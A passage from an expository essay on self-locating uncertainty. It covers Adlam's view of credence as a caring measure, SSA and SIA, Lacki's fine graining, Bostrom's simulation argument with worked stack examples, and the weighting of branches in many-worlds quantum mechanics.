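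The objection about risk and uncertainty is harder to answer. The best reply is that Dr Evil has ten minutes to decide, and a wide range of probabilities doesn't settle what he should do. Weatherson accepts this and quotes Keynes, who thought that practical people have to act as if they had proper probabilities even when they have none. If Dr Evil must act on some number, 1/2 is the only one that treats both candidates alike. This is a decent argument for acting as if the two were equally likely, but a weaker one for believing that they are.

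### Credence as a way of caring

Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that when all the observers you might be are in the same world, all ways of dividing credence among them that follow the laws of probability are equally rational.

Her argument depends on a distinction between pure and superficial self-locating uncertainty. The uncertainty is pure when all the candidates belong to the same possible world, and superficial when each belongs to a different one. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has the superficial kind. The sleeper woke at only one time, and a process in her body determined when, so she is asking how long a certain person slept. Anyone else could ask that about her and reach the same credences. Dr Evil's uncertainty is pure because the man on the moon and the man in the laboratory both exist, and no physical process determined which of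 them he is.

A small change can turn pure uncertainty about which observer you are into ordinary uncertainty about the world. In one thought experiment, researchers make two copies of a woman, destroy the original, and dye one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Until they see their hair, the copies are in pure uncertainty. But if one of the dyes stings the eyes, and the copies don't know which, the copy with sore eyes can ask whether the woman with sore eyes has blue hair, which is an ordinary question about what the world is like.

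People often defend equal credence by pointing out that a group does best if all its members bet according to it. Bostrom argued this way about a dungeon in which 90% of the prisoners would win their bets. Adlam asks why someone who only wants to win money for herself should care how the group does. She can't favour herself because she can't tell which member she is, but that doesn't mean she must count everyone's winnings equally.

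To show this, Adlam imagines that researchers make five copies of her, destroy the original body, and give the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random. They keep the copies in comas for a year and feed each in proportion to her number, so that the five end up with very different weights. On waking, before she can tell how heavy she is, each copy bets on her own number. All five are in the same state, so they all make the same bet. If body mass ends up exactly proportional to the numbers, these are the results:

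| All five bet on | Copies who win | Share of total body mass that wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 5 | 2/18 |
| 2 | 1 of 5 | 2/18 |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 4/18 |
| 10 | 1 of 5 | 10/18 |

If the copies want the largest combined winnings, they should bet on 1. But they might care more about heavier copies because they think more of a person is better, an idea Adlam adapts from the philosopher David Albert. In that case they should bet on 10. This remains the best of these bets even if the body masses don't match the numbers exactly, as long as the heaviest copy weighs more than twice as much as a copy numbered 1 and more than either of the other two.

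Copies who bet on 10 act like someone with a credence of 10/18 in being the heaviest. In general, the copies bet best by acting as if their credence in being each candidate were the weight they give to that candidate's winnings, divided by the sum of all the weights. Once they have decided what they care about, no question is left for evidence to settle, whereas someone who wants to win as much as possible on a biased die still has to find out how it is biased. Adlam concludes that in practice these credences act as a caring measure, a set of weights for how much someone values what happens to each candidate. Hilary Greaves had proposed the idea for many-worlds physics.

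Dr Evil's remark that he doesn't care about duplicates looks more reasonable on this view. He can give all the weight to the man on the moon and refuse to surrender. But the duplicate will also refuse, out of concern for a man on the moon who isn't him, and the Force will torture him for it. Few people in the duplicate's position would think they had reasoned well.

The betting argument shows that bets can't settle what the copies should believe, but not that there is nothing for them to believe. A copy might care most about the heaviest copy and still wonder whether she is that copy, just as a mother might give everything for her son's happiness without believing that she is her son.

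Adlam has a separate argument about belief, which starts from Bertrand's paradox, in which treating all possibilities as equally likely gives different answers depending on how one divides them up. In her example, a needle falls on a floor of wooden boards, each as wide as the needle is long. If every angle is equally likely, the chance that the needle crosses a crack is about 64%. If instead every distance between its two ends, measured across the boards, is equally likely, the chance is 50%. The right answer depends on how people drop the needle. If they drop it without aiming, all angles are equally likely and an experiment will confirm the 64% figure, but if they aim at the cracks, neither figure is right.

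In ordinary cases, spreading credence evenly works when it matches a symmetry in the process that produces the result. In pure self-locating uncertainty, no process puts you in one place or another, so there is no such symmetry for an even spread to match. Adlam sees no reason to divide the possibilities into five equally probable people rather than into equal amounts of body mass.

The philosopher David Builes defends a version of the indifference principle. He observes that it specifies how to divide the possibilities, into the most specific situations you could be in, and that none of the usual reasons for favouring one possibility applies. Adlam replies that one could also adopt a principle of treating the sides of a die as equally likely, which would be wrong whenever the die was weighted. She adds that in pure cases there could never be a reason to favour one candidate, which is different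 from having reasons that balance. Builes also argues that if you are more confident of being one candidate, you know that your twin is equally confident of being that candidate, and you can't both be right. But whenever rationality permits more than one answer, equally rational people can disagree, and they can't both be right either.

The comparison with Bertrand's paradox is only partly convincing. A copy who asks which of the five women she is has five possible answers. "The third kilogram of the heaviest one" is not among them, because a kilogram of a person is not an observer. But the five answers need not be equally probable, just as the six outcomes of a weighted die are not. A defender of indifference has to add that we should give answers equal credence when nothing could favour any of them, and there doesn't seem to be a further argument for that.

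Adlam's view is harder to accept when the numbers are large. If a thousand copies all have blue hair, each can be certain that hers is blue. If just one has green hair, it seems that each should still be almost certain. On Adlam's view, each may be as confident as she likes that hers is green. Adlam considers a similar case, in which one of a thousand candidates is a simulation. She answers that when none of them is, your certainty that you aren't a simulation can rest on a fact about the world, that nobody with your experiences is one. When one of them is a simulation, she says, that is no longer a fact. The answer is consistent, but many people would rather accept equal credence as basic.

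### Cases that mix both kinds of uncertainty

Sleeping Beauty is unsure both which world she is in and where she is in it. Adlam mostly sets such cases aside, but she says that on her view there may be a right credence for each whole world, and each person is free to divide that credence among the candidates in that world. Beauty should therefore give heads 1/2 and split the 1/2 for tails between Monday and Tuesday as she likes. If she learns that it is Monday, she has only learned where she is within each world, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

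This position is called double halfing. It gives the two answers Armstrong thought most people wanted, but it abandons the standard way of updating.

The betting argument alone doesn't establish double halfing. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. She breaks even at a price of 1/3 if she counts the results of every waking in full, and at 1/2 if she counts each tails waking as half. Her goals determine how she counts the wakings, but the price also depends on the coin, which she can't control. To reach double halfing, Adlam needs the further premise that learning where you are within a world never changes your credence in that world.

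This premise would create a problem for cosmology. In Bostrom's big universe, each possible temperature of the background radiation is measured by some observer. Under this premise, our own measurement of 2.7 kelvin would be evidence only about where we are, and it couldn't favour the theory that predicts 2.7. Adlam is willing to give up some reasoning about multiverses, but in a big enough universe the premise would require giving up ordinary astronomy too.

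### When the candidates live in different worlds

The Philosophy Defense Force never lies, so the people Dr Evil might be all live in one world. If the Force sometimes bluffed, he would also need a credence that the message was true, and he could use the indifference principle only to divide that credence between being the original and being the duplicate. Suppose the message's ordinary probability is 10%. With SSA, and a reference class of people who read the message, he leaves it at 10% and gives 5% to being the duplicate. With SIA, he doubles the weight of the world where the message is true, because two people read it there, so his credence in the message rises to about 18% and he gives about 9% to being the duplicate.

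The difference grows with the number of copies. If the Force claims a million duplicates, and the ordinary probability that this is true is one in a thousand, the probability stays the same under SSA but rises to 99.9% under SIA. Under SIA, the Force could therefore convince Dr Evil of almost anything by claiming more duplicates, unless the ordinary probability he gives the claim shrinks as fast as the claimed number grows.

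In cosmology this problem is known as the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories that the evidence supports equally, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Even if the result were a million times as probable under the theory with fewer observers, the philosopher would still favour the other by a million to one. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, adds that nobody really starts out thinking that a future spread across the galaxy is 10²⁰ times as likely as extinction in 2100, and then moves to even odds on learning that the year is 2021.

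SSA doesn't favour big worlds in this way, but its results depend on the reference class. About 109 billion people have been born so far. Suppose one theory says humanity will end after 200 billion births and another says 200 trillion. If your reference class is all humans who ever live, you are a thousand times less likely to have your particular place in the birth order on the second theory, because there are a thousand times as many places. If you thought the theories equally likely beforehand, you should now favour the earlier end by a thousand to one. This is the doomsday argument. SIA cancels it by giving the larger population starting odds of a thousand to one.

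Lacki takes the same reasoning to an absurd conclusion. Your initial credence in solipsism, the idea that you are the only conscious being, might be one in a billion. If solipsism is true, a randomly chosen observer is certain to be you. If about 100 billion people are real, the chance is one in 100 billion. The fact that you are you therefore favours solipsism by 100 billion to one, which should raise your credence in it to about 99%.

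You can avoid this by choosing a narrower reference class. The narrowest contains only observers with exactly your evidence, which makes n equal to N in every world where you might exist. Worlds are then not penalised for containing other kinds of people, so doomsday and solipsism no longer follow. But theories of a big universe are also not penalised for making your observations rare, so a reading of 2.7 kelvin no longer favours one over another. A useful class has to be wide enough for such a reading to count as evidence but narrow enough to avoid solipsism, and there is no agreed way to find one.

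### Weighted fine graining

Lacki tries to avoid both problems by keeping two sets of credences. One covers physical theories. The other covers, for each theory, where you might be if that theory is true. Learning only where you are changes the second set but does not directly make any theory more or less likely.

What Lacki calls fine graining lets you learn about the world from your own observations without assuming, as SSA does, that you are typical. Suppose an urn contains either one ball, numbered 1, or ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and you give each theory a credence of 1/2. You and 99 other people each draw a ball and put it back, without telling anyone the result. You draw ball 1. Lacki breaks the ten-ball theory into 10¹⁰⁰ detailed versions, each of which specifies what every named person draws. Someone draws ball 1 in almost all of these versions, but you draw it in only a tenth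 of them. The ten-ball theory therefore keeps a tenth of its credence and the one-ball theory keeps all of its own, so your credence in the one-ball theory rises to 10/11.

Lacki applies this to an experiment like Beauty's, in which the researchers have chosen either a short run, on Monday only, or a long run, on Monday and Tuesday. You don't know how they chose. If the long run includes a waking on both days, someone wakes on Monday in either run, so learning that it is Monday leaves your credence in the short run at 1/2. If the long run includes a waking on only one day, and you don't know which, there might have been no Monday waking. Learning that it is Monday is then evidence about the world, and it raises your credence in the short run to 2/3.

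Sometimes you can't tell whether your evidence supports a theory until you know where you are. In the weighted version of the proposal, for each place you might be, you work out provisional credences in the theories and weight them by your credence in being there. The weights change as you learn more about your location, and they act as a reference class to which a place can belong by degrees. On this proposal, the doomsday argument fails when people apply it to themselves, and the presumptuous philosopher can no longer claim trillion-to-one odds for the theory with more observers.

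The proposal has its own difficulties. In an infinite universe, every named person has copies who draw every ball, so names aren't enough. Lacki therefore numbers the copies of the Earth, starting with ours as Earth 1, and considers what each detailed version implies for Earth 1. He can't allow the same move in Beauty's case, because calling today "day 1" would bring back the shift towards the short run. His reason is that in her case the theory itself fixes which day gets which result. The distinction is fair, but the rule still depends on when one may label something as "ours".

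The answers also depend on whether the experiment is repeated. If the researchers choose afresh between a short and a long run many times, then in nearly every possible sequence about half the runs are short, and those contain about a third of the wakings. Your credence that you are in a short run should then be close to 1/3, instead of the 1/2 it was for a single run. Lacki admits it is odd that the answer could depend on whether there is a multiverse. He too relies on a principle of indifference when he needs to divide credence evenly among indistinguishable possibilities.

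### The choices open to a reasoner

The woman in the white room knows which world she is in, so she only has to choose a rule for dividing her credence within it. If she chooses equal credence, she can defend 1/2 as a default but cannot prove it, and anyone who can copy her can threaten her as the Force threatened Dr Evil. If she prefers Weatherson's range of probabilities, she doesn't have to claim knowledge she lacks, but she needs another way to make decisions that depend on which woman she is. If she agrees with Adlam, she can choose her own numbers, but she must accept that a copy who feels sure of being the one in a thousand with green hair is just as rational as she is.

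Beauty doesn't know which world she is in, so she also needs a rule for comparing worlds. Under SIA, she doesn't need to choose a reference class, but she must be extremely confident that she is in a world with many observers before she has looked at anything. SSA lets her keep the ordinary probabilities until she learns more about where she is, if she can defend a reference class. Double halfing and Lacki's proposal give her a credence of 1/2 in heads both before and after she learns that it is Monday, but she has to give up standard updating.

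Equal credence seems the best choice when one world contains a known, finite number of candidates, because the alternatives either give no guidance or permit too much. No rule for comparing worlds is as well supported. Someone who reaches a surprising conclusion with one such rule should redo the reasoning with the others before relying on it.

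## Estimating your place in a stack of simulations

The Philosophy Defense Force told Dr Evil how many duplicates of him it had made, but nobody has told us how many people live in simulations, if any do. In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Nick Bostrom tried to work out the share of people who are simulated from what advanced civilisations could simulate and how many of them would do so.

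### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom considered ancestor simulations, in which a technologically mature civilisation simulates people living before that stage in enough detail to make them conscious. He assumed that computers can support consciousness, and that a mature civilisation could run huge numbers of these simulations with a tiny fraction of its resources. By his figures, which Carlsmith quotes, simulating all of human history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, and a computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10⁴² every second. Even at the higher estimate, that computer could simulate human history a million times a second. The simulators would save computation by leaving out the inside of the Earth, simulating distant stars only roughly, and editing the brain of anyone who noticed a mistake.

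Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it matures, p the share of civilisations that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each of those runs. An average civilisation then accounts for H unsimulated people and p × N × H simulated ones. The simulated share of all these people is

f = pNH / (pNH + H) = pN / (pN + 1).

If one civilisation in a thousand runs a million ancestor simulations, pN is 1,000 and f is 99.9%. For f to be 1/2 or less, pN must be 1 or less, and since N could be enormous, p would have to be close to zero. Civilisations might not run ancestor simulations because they die out first or because they don't want to. Bostrom therefore concluded that at least one of these is true:

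- Almost no civilisations at our stage survive to technological maturity.
- Almost no mature civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
- Almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

The last step uses a version of the indifference principle, which says that if we learned that almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated, we should be almost certain that we are too. These people don't all have exactly the same evidence, so Bostrom adds the condition that nothing about our own experiences makes them more likely inside a simulation than outside one. He does not claim to have shown that we are simulated. He first suggested dividing credence about evenly among the three alternatives, and later gave the third a probability of around 20%.

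### A gap in the formula

H cancels out only if the civilisations that run simulations had, on average, as many early people as civilisations in general. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, pointed out that this might be false. Carlsmith gives an example with two civilisations. One has 10 early people and later runs 1,000 simulations of 10 people each. The other has a billion early people and runs no simulations. Here p is 1/2 and N is 1,000, so the formula gives the simulated share of people as 500/501. The actual share is about 1 in 100,000, because there are 10,000 simulated people and just over a billion unsimulated ones.

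The corrected formula is f = pN / (pN + H/S), where S is the average number of early people in the civilisations that run simulations. Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two patches. One assumes that the early stage does not last vastly longer in some civilisations than in others, which keeps H/S from becoming huge. If pN is a million and H/S is a thousand, f is still 99.9%. The other uses what people know about their place in history. If you knew you were among the first ten people in your civilisation, you could ignore nearly all of the billion in Carlsmith's example. That would leave 10,000 simulated people and 20 unsimulated ones, so the simulated share would again be 500 in 501.

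Wehr (2017) tried to write both patched arguments in formal logic and reported serious errors in each. In his draft, he repairs them but concludes that the repaired arguments are much less impressive than they first appeared. The gap seems a limited problem, because it changes the conclusion only if the simulators' early populations were smaller than average by a factor comparable to pN.

### What a simulated person could know about computers

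Suppose the argument persuades a woman that she is probably simulated. She estimated the available computing power from the physics of the world around her. But if she is simulated, the computer running her is in another world, which she has never observed and whose physics may differ. The physicist Max Tegmark raised this objection. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) reply in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* that the objection assumes we are in a simulation, though they grant that it casts doubt on our guesses about the simulators' machines.

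That reply misses the difficulty. As the argument makes it more likely that the woman is simulated, it weakens the evidence it rests on. In Carlsmith's numerical example, she is 99% confident in her figures and thinks that, if they are right, there is a one in three chance that she is simulated. She must then be at least 97% confident in the figures even on the assumption that she is simulated. To bring that confidence below 50%, she would have to lower the one in three chance to less than one in 99.

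Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, objects that the argument trusts some of our evidence but not the rest. We seem to know that the stars are real at least as well as we know how fast a planet-sized computer could run. But in a simulation with Bostrom's shortcuts the stars would be fake, so if we trusted all our evidence equally, we could conclude that we are not in such a simulation.

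Carlsmith avoids both objections by dropping the figures and keeping only a constraint on credence, which anyone can accept without a view about computers. Supposing you live in a world with R simulated people like you for every unsimulated one, you should think yourself R times as likely to be simulated as not. If R is 999,999 and your credence that you live in such a world is 20%, your credence that you live there unsimulated can be at most one in five million.

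Carlsmith supports the constraint with a story about a scientist in a white room with a red button. According to a sign, if she is unsimulated, pressing the button will create a billion simulated people with experiences exactly like hers. If she is already simulated, pressing it will do nothing. She plans to press it, so it would be odd for her to feel sure that she is the one unsimulated scientist.

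Now suppose the machine is slightly faulty, and each simulated scientist sees a different pattern of random specks of light. The scientist can rule out being anyone who sees a different pattern from hers, but she doesn't know whether hers is the one the original sees. The original is no more likely to see any given pattern than a particular simulated scientist is. So Carlsmith thinks she should be just as doubtful that she is the original, even though no two scientists in the room's history have the same evidence.

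The reasoning may extend even to simulations of creatures unlike you. Suppose a trustworthy government promises never to simulate humans, but to run a billion simulations of squid people with tentacles. You have hands, so you seem not to be one of the simulations. Carlsmith points out that lions could be simulating humans whose governments promise to simulate squids, and could switch everything off before that happens. If that scenario was about as likely to begin with as the one where you're an original, having hands is little evidence that you aren't simulated. Carlsmith's best guess is that the constraint applies here too, though he admits that many people's intuitions go the other way.

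Someone who is sure she isn't simulated, but gives 20% probability to a world where nearly everyone like her is simulated, has to change one of these beliefs. The constraint doesn't determine which. She could keep the 20% and accept that almost all of it is credence in being simulated herself. Or she could cut it to nearly nothing, which Carlsmith compares to deciding that the red button must be about to malfunction. To choose, she has to compare worlds with different numbers of observers, which requires a rule such as SSA or SIA.

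### A stack of 1,111 populations

The two rules are easiest to compare in a small example with two possible worlds, which start out equally likely. In one, a single base-level population runs no simulations. In the other, the base population runs 10 simulations, each simulated population at depths 1 and 2 runs 10 more, and those at depth 3 run none. All the populations are the same size, and nothing in anyone's experience shows which level they are on. The second world contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 populations. It has a definite base level, unlike the self-simulating universes Wolpert described.

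A woman who knew she lived in the stack would assign a probability of 1/1,111 to being at the base level under either rule. Bostrom's formula gives the same probability if p is 1, for the one unsimulated civilisation, and N is 1,110. N has to include the simulations inside simulations.

She doesn't know which world she lives in. Under SSA, she keeps a credence of 1/2 in each world. She is certain to be at the base level in the world without simulations, and has a 1/1,111 chance of being there in the stack. Her credence in being at a base level is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/1,111, or about 50%. Under SIA, she divides her credence equally among the 1,112 populations she might belong to, 1 in the world without simulations and 1,111 in the stack. Two of these are at a base level, so her credence in being at a base level is 2/1,112, or about 0.2%.

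Now she learns that her own population never runs simulations. That rules out the upper levels of the stack, including its base, so she is at a base level only if she lives in the world without simulations. The table also shows the result if she learns the opposite.

| What she knows about her own population | Credence in being at the base level, SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 2/1,112 |
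| It never runs simulations | 0.53 | 1/1,001 |
| It runs simulations | 1/111 | 1/111 |

The SSA figures are based on a reference class that includes everyone in every population. In the world without simulations, she was certain to find that her population runs none. In the stack, the chance was about 90%, because 1,000 of the 1,111 populations run none. The discovery therefore raises her credence in the world without simulations from 0.50 to 1 / (1 + 1,000/1,111), or 0.53. If her reference class contained only people with her exact evidence, her credence would stay at 0.50.

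Under SIA, the same discovery makes her less confident of being at the base level, because it rules out one of the two base populations but only 110 of the 1,110 simulated ones. Of the 1,001 populations that remain, only one is at the base level.

If her population runs simulations, she must be in one of the stack's 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 populations that run them. The rules then give the same answer, because only one world is left to consider.

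We know that our own civilisation hasn't run any simulations yet, but not that it never will. In a stack of ancestor simulations, every population would go through an early period when it could make the same observation. If the 1,111 populations consist of people in that period, our observation rules out none of them, and the first row of the table still applies.

The astronomer David Kipping's *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) gives the kind of answer in the SSA column. Kipping starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that there are no simulations and that there are many. The probability that we are simulated then rises towards 50% as the number of simulations under the second hypothesis grows, but never reaches it. If humanity ever starts to run such simulations, it becomes very probable that we are simulated ourselves.

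Kipping is right that Bostrom's ratio is no use until we know how likely the simulations are to exist. But the 50% figure comes from starting with even odds. Someone who began with 90% credence in the stack would give only about 10% to being at the base level, even under SSA. Under SIA, someone who began with even odds would still conclude that they are almost certainly simulated.

SSA can also count against simulations in a way the example leaves out. A mature civilisation might have more ordinary citizens than simulated people. If those citizens belong to our reference class, finding ourselves at an early stage would be surprising in a world full of mature civilisations. Carlsmith notes that SSA would then shift credence away from such worlds, including those with simulations.

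### Thomas's expected ratio

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Simulation Expectation* (2024) that the reasoning leads to near certainty that we are simulated. Carlsmith examines a 2021 version of the argument. As before, R is the number of simulated people like you for each unsimulated one. Consider three possibilities:

- You are unsimulated and R is 0.
- You are unsimulated and R is a billion.
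- You are simulated and R is a billion.

Suppose that, if you are unsimulated, you think there is a 99% chance that there are no simulations and a 1% chance that there are a billion for each unsimulated observer like you. By Carlsmith's constraint, you are a billion times as likely to be simulated in the crowded world as to be unsimulated there. Since the crowded world accounts for only 1% of your chance of being unsimulated, you are ten million times as likely to be simulated in it as to be unsimulated at all. In general, the odds that you are simulated must be at least as high as the average R you would expect if you weren't. Even a small chance of an enormous R can make that average enormous.

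Carlsmith tests this on a world where simulations look almost impossible. Brains seem to need physics that computers can't handle, everyone finds simulating people horrifying, and an asteroid is about to hit the Earth. The best forecasters still give a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will someday run a billion billion ancestor simulations. That makes the expected ratio a billion to one, so anyone who adopts the forecasters' numbers should be almost certain she is simulated.

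Carlsmith thinks she doesn't have to adopt them, because the forecasters assumed they were unsimulated. In the example with three possibilities, she might have started with a 99% probability that there are no simulations and a 1% probability that she is unsimulated in the crowded world. She can move almost all of the 1% to being simulated and keep the 99% unchanged. This changes what she would expect if she were unsimulated, but she had to change some belief anyway.

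Whether she can do this depends on how she compares worlds. Under SIA, if she supposes that she is at a base level, the two worlds keep their even odds. She then expects an average of 555 simulated populations, so the odds that she is simulated are 555 to 1, and the probability that she is at the base level is 2/1,112. Under SSA, the same supposition makes the stack very unlikely, because so few of its people live at the base. The expected number of simulated populations falls to just under 1, and the odds that she is simulated are just under even.

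Carlsmith's way of avoiding Thomas's conclusion therefore suits SSA better than SIA, although Carlsmith prefers SIA. Someone who accepts SIA can avoid the conclusion only by giving worlds with many people a much lower probability before counting those people.

### Computing power at each depth

In the stack, each population above the bottom level could simulate 10 others as large as itself. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020) argue in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* that similar civilisations could not sustain this from one level to the next.

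They accept that the base level could have immense computing power. The laws of physics seem to allow about 10⁵⁰ operations per second for each kilogram of matter, while a human brain may perform about 10¹⁶. A computer as heavy as a brain, running at a billionth of that limit, could simulate 1.4 × 10²⁵ brains.

The simulators also have to work out what those brains would see. Bostrom thought this would take little computation because the human senses take in only about 10⁸ bits per second. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard answer that a small output can still be hard to compute, just as chess is hard to solve even though a game can end in only three ways. They expect simulators to save effort by computing fine detail only when someone looks closely enough to notice.

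This becomes much harder when the simulated people build computers of their own, because the level above has to carry out every operation those computers perform. Suppose people at every level use an average of X operations each to run simulations. To support an average simulated person, the level above must carry out her X operations and also simulate her brain and surroundings. That takes more than X operations, but the level above has only X per person. Each level must therefore have fewer people than the one above it, counting everyone who ever lives there.

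No computer is perfectly efficient, which lowers the limit further. Let e be the number of simulated operations that the level above gets from each physical operation, and r the population of each level divided by that of the level above. Then r is less than e. If the base population is 1, the whole stack contains 1 + r + r² + …, which cannot exceed 1/(1 − r). The simulated share is therefore at most r, which is less than e. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think e is probably below 1/2, in which case most people live at the base level. If r were 1/2 instead of 10, about 53% of the people in a stack of depth 3 would live at the base.

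This conclusion depends on the levels being alike. Simulators could save most of the computing power by switching off each simulation before the people inside it built powerful computers. They could still simulate billions of people for each person at the base, but the stack would have only one simulated level. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard acknowledge that their conclusion requires the assumption that simulated civilisations run simulations too. Their limit is a good reason to doubt that we are deep in a stack, but a weaker reason to doubt that we are simulated at all.

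A simulation deep in a stack would also be precarious, because a war or a loss of interest at any level above could end it. If it ran slowly, the people in it wouldn't notice, because their thoughts would slow down too, but whole civilisations might rise and fall above them within a single simulated lifetime. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard therefore treat the long survival of our world as evidence that we are not very far down, provided its long past is real.

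### Leaving out the number of copies

All these calculations assume that we can count observers. This is difficult when there are infinitely many, as it was for Morgan and her duplicates, but even a finite count can be unclear. Turchin and colleagues discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which someone slices a computer into two thinner ones, each running the same mind on half the energy. If each counts as a separate observer, the slicing doubles the number of observers you might be without changing what the mind experiences.

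Turchin and colleagues propose weighting each mind by the energy its computation uses. If a simulated mind used a millionth of the energy of a brain, and there were a billion simulated minds for each brain, the simulated minds would still outweigh the brains by a thousand to one. This solves the problem of slicing, but it is hard to see why you should be more likely to be a mind that uses more energy, just as it is hard to see why one of Adlam's copies should be more likely to be a copy with more body mass.

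*Algorithmic idealism*, by the physicist Markus Müller, identifies you with your self state, an abstract pattern, wherever it exists. Müller asks only what you will experience next, without counting copies. He postulates that your self state alone determines how likely each next self state is, and that these probabilities are the ones a universal method of induction would assign.

In Müller's simplest model, the pattern is a string of 0s and 1s, and each new moment adds a digit. The chance that the next digit is a 1 is calculated by Solomonoff induction. This method uses an imaginary computer that runs random programs, with a fair coin deciding each digit of the program. A particular program of 20 digits has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, so a given short program is much more likely than a given long one. Among the cases in which the computer has printed your string so far, the chance of a 1 is the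 proportion in which it prints a 1 next. If your string is a long run of n 1s, the chance of a 0 is roughly 1/n for most values of n, because a program that prints 1s forever is usually much shorter than one that switches to 0 after exactly n 1s.

If a computable process generates the digits, a theorem guarantees that these predictions will almost certainly approach the true probabilities as the string grows. Müller uses the theorem to argue that his theory agrees with physics in ordinary life, as long as the laws of physics are computable. Agents should also tend to find themselves in what looks like an external world with simple laws, because simple programs carry more weight.

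The theory gives a different answer from the simulation argument when there are many copies. Suppose a million simulated copies of you are about to see the Moon vanish and a laughing creature take its place, while one unsimulated copy is about to have a normal evening. Someone who counts copies should expect the creature, but Müller expects the normal evening, because it takes less information to continue the regularities in your memory than to continue them and then replace the Moon. For the same reason, he would expect ordinary life on Earth to continue even if random fluctuations had produced far more brains like yours than evolution had.

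This doesn't make it likely that you are unsimulated. If simulators run a perfect copy of the base level and never interfere, people on both levels have the same experiences, and Müller thinks there is no further fact about which level you are on. He would therefore reject both 0.50 and 2/1,112 as answers for the stack. A simulation makes a difference only if information enters from outside, for example when the simulators intervene.

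Müller imagines that you are watching a simulated woman called Charlie and decide to put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. The woman on your screen is astonished. But Charlie's pattern just before the rabbit appeared was the same as it would have been without your interference, so she will most likely go on to an afternoon without a rabbit. Müller calls the astonished woman a probabilistic changeling because she remembers Charlie's life and is as conscious as Charlie was, but Charlie was very unlikely to become her.

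Müller says much the same about switching a simulation off. If the simulation is closed to outside influence, Charlie's pattern still has the same likely continuations after you turn off the computer. She goes on living in her world, but you can no longer see her. He compares a closed simulation to a movie rather than a zoo. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard, by contrast, treat a shutdown as the end of everyone inside.

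Nobody outside the simulation could check which of these views is right. In the 2026 version of *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller replies that a single theory makes both the predictions that everyone can check and the private ones, so confirming the public predictions supports the private ones. That support is weak here because ordinary physics combined with the indifference principle makes the same public predictions but differs about the creature and the Moon. The simplest model also assumes that people never forget anything, which Müller acknowledges is unrealistic and is trying to fix. Anyone who switched off a simulation because of this theory would be relying on the part of it that nobody else can test.

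## Weighting the branches of a process that splits

In the stack of simulations, every population received the same credence, regardless of how it came to exist. Some people think a population's history should affect its credence, and a case with three observers shows why.

Technicians split a sleeping woman into two copies, A and B, neither with a better claim to be the original. An hour later, with both still asleep, they split B into B1 and B2. The three women wake in identical rooms, knowing the whole procedure but not which of them they are. If each woman weights the three candidates equally, she gives a probability of 1/3 to being each one. If she instead divides the probability equally at each split, she gives 1/2 to being A and 1/4 each to being B1 and B2.

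The indifference principle requires counting, since the three women live in one world and have the same evidence. Weighting by descent also depends on details that seem irrelevant to a woman who has just woken up, such as which scan the technicians used. Suppose they freeze everyone between the two copyings, then make B2 from their old scan of the original woman instead of from B. B2 is the same, atom for atom, but all three women now descend directly from the original, so weighting by descent gives each of them 1/3.

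Descent looks better if the women are awake between the copyings. Suppose A and B are sitting in their rooms, each with a credence of 1/2 in being A, and at noon the technicians copy B without anyone feeling it. A woman who counts must then lower her credence in being A to 1/3, even though she knew about the copying all along and, if she is A, nothing has happened to her.

A bookmaker could exploit this. Before noon he offers a bet that pays A $15 and costs B $15. After noon he offers another that costs A $20 and pays B1 and B2 $10 each. A woman who counts considers each bet fair when he offers it, but if she takes both, she loses $5 whoever she is. The figures come from a quantum version of the case that the philosopher Charles Sebens and the physicist Sean Carroll discuss.

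In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2015) argue that such bets don't refute counting, because Dr Evil can lose money in the same way. Before the duplication he is certain that he is Dr Evil, so he takes a bet that will pay Dr Evil $100 and cost the duplicate $300. Afterwards he gives each identity a credence of 1/2, so he considers it fair to bet $200 at even odds that he is the duplicate. Both men end up $100 down. Anyone who accepts equal credence for Dr Evil has already accepted that copying can shift credences in a way that a bookmaker can exploit.

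The order of copying should matter if it leaves a trace the women can find, such as an extra needle mark on B1 and B2. The descent figures are also right if the second step chooses between B1 and B2 instead of making both. If a coin toss makes that choice, only two women wake, and each should give 1/2 to being A, 1/4 to being B1 and 1/4 to being B2. Otherwise, counting seems right for copied people, but it gives the wrong answers in quantum physics.

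### Branches with unequal weights

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a state that combines several possible results, such as "spin up" and "spin down". Each possible result has a number called an amplitude. When someone measures the particle, she sees only one result. Under the Born rule, the probability of each result is its squared amplitude.

In the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, both results occur. The superposition spreads to the instrument, the room and the experimenter, until its parts no longer affect one another. Physicists call this process decoherence and call the parts branches. One branch contains an experimenter who sees "up", and another contains one who sees "down". A branch's weight is its squared amplitude. If a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one.

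Defenders of this view have to explain what a probability could be when every result occurs, and why it should equal the branch weight. In *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, Ridley (2025) calls these the incoherence problem and the quantitative problem.

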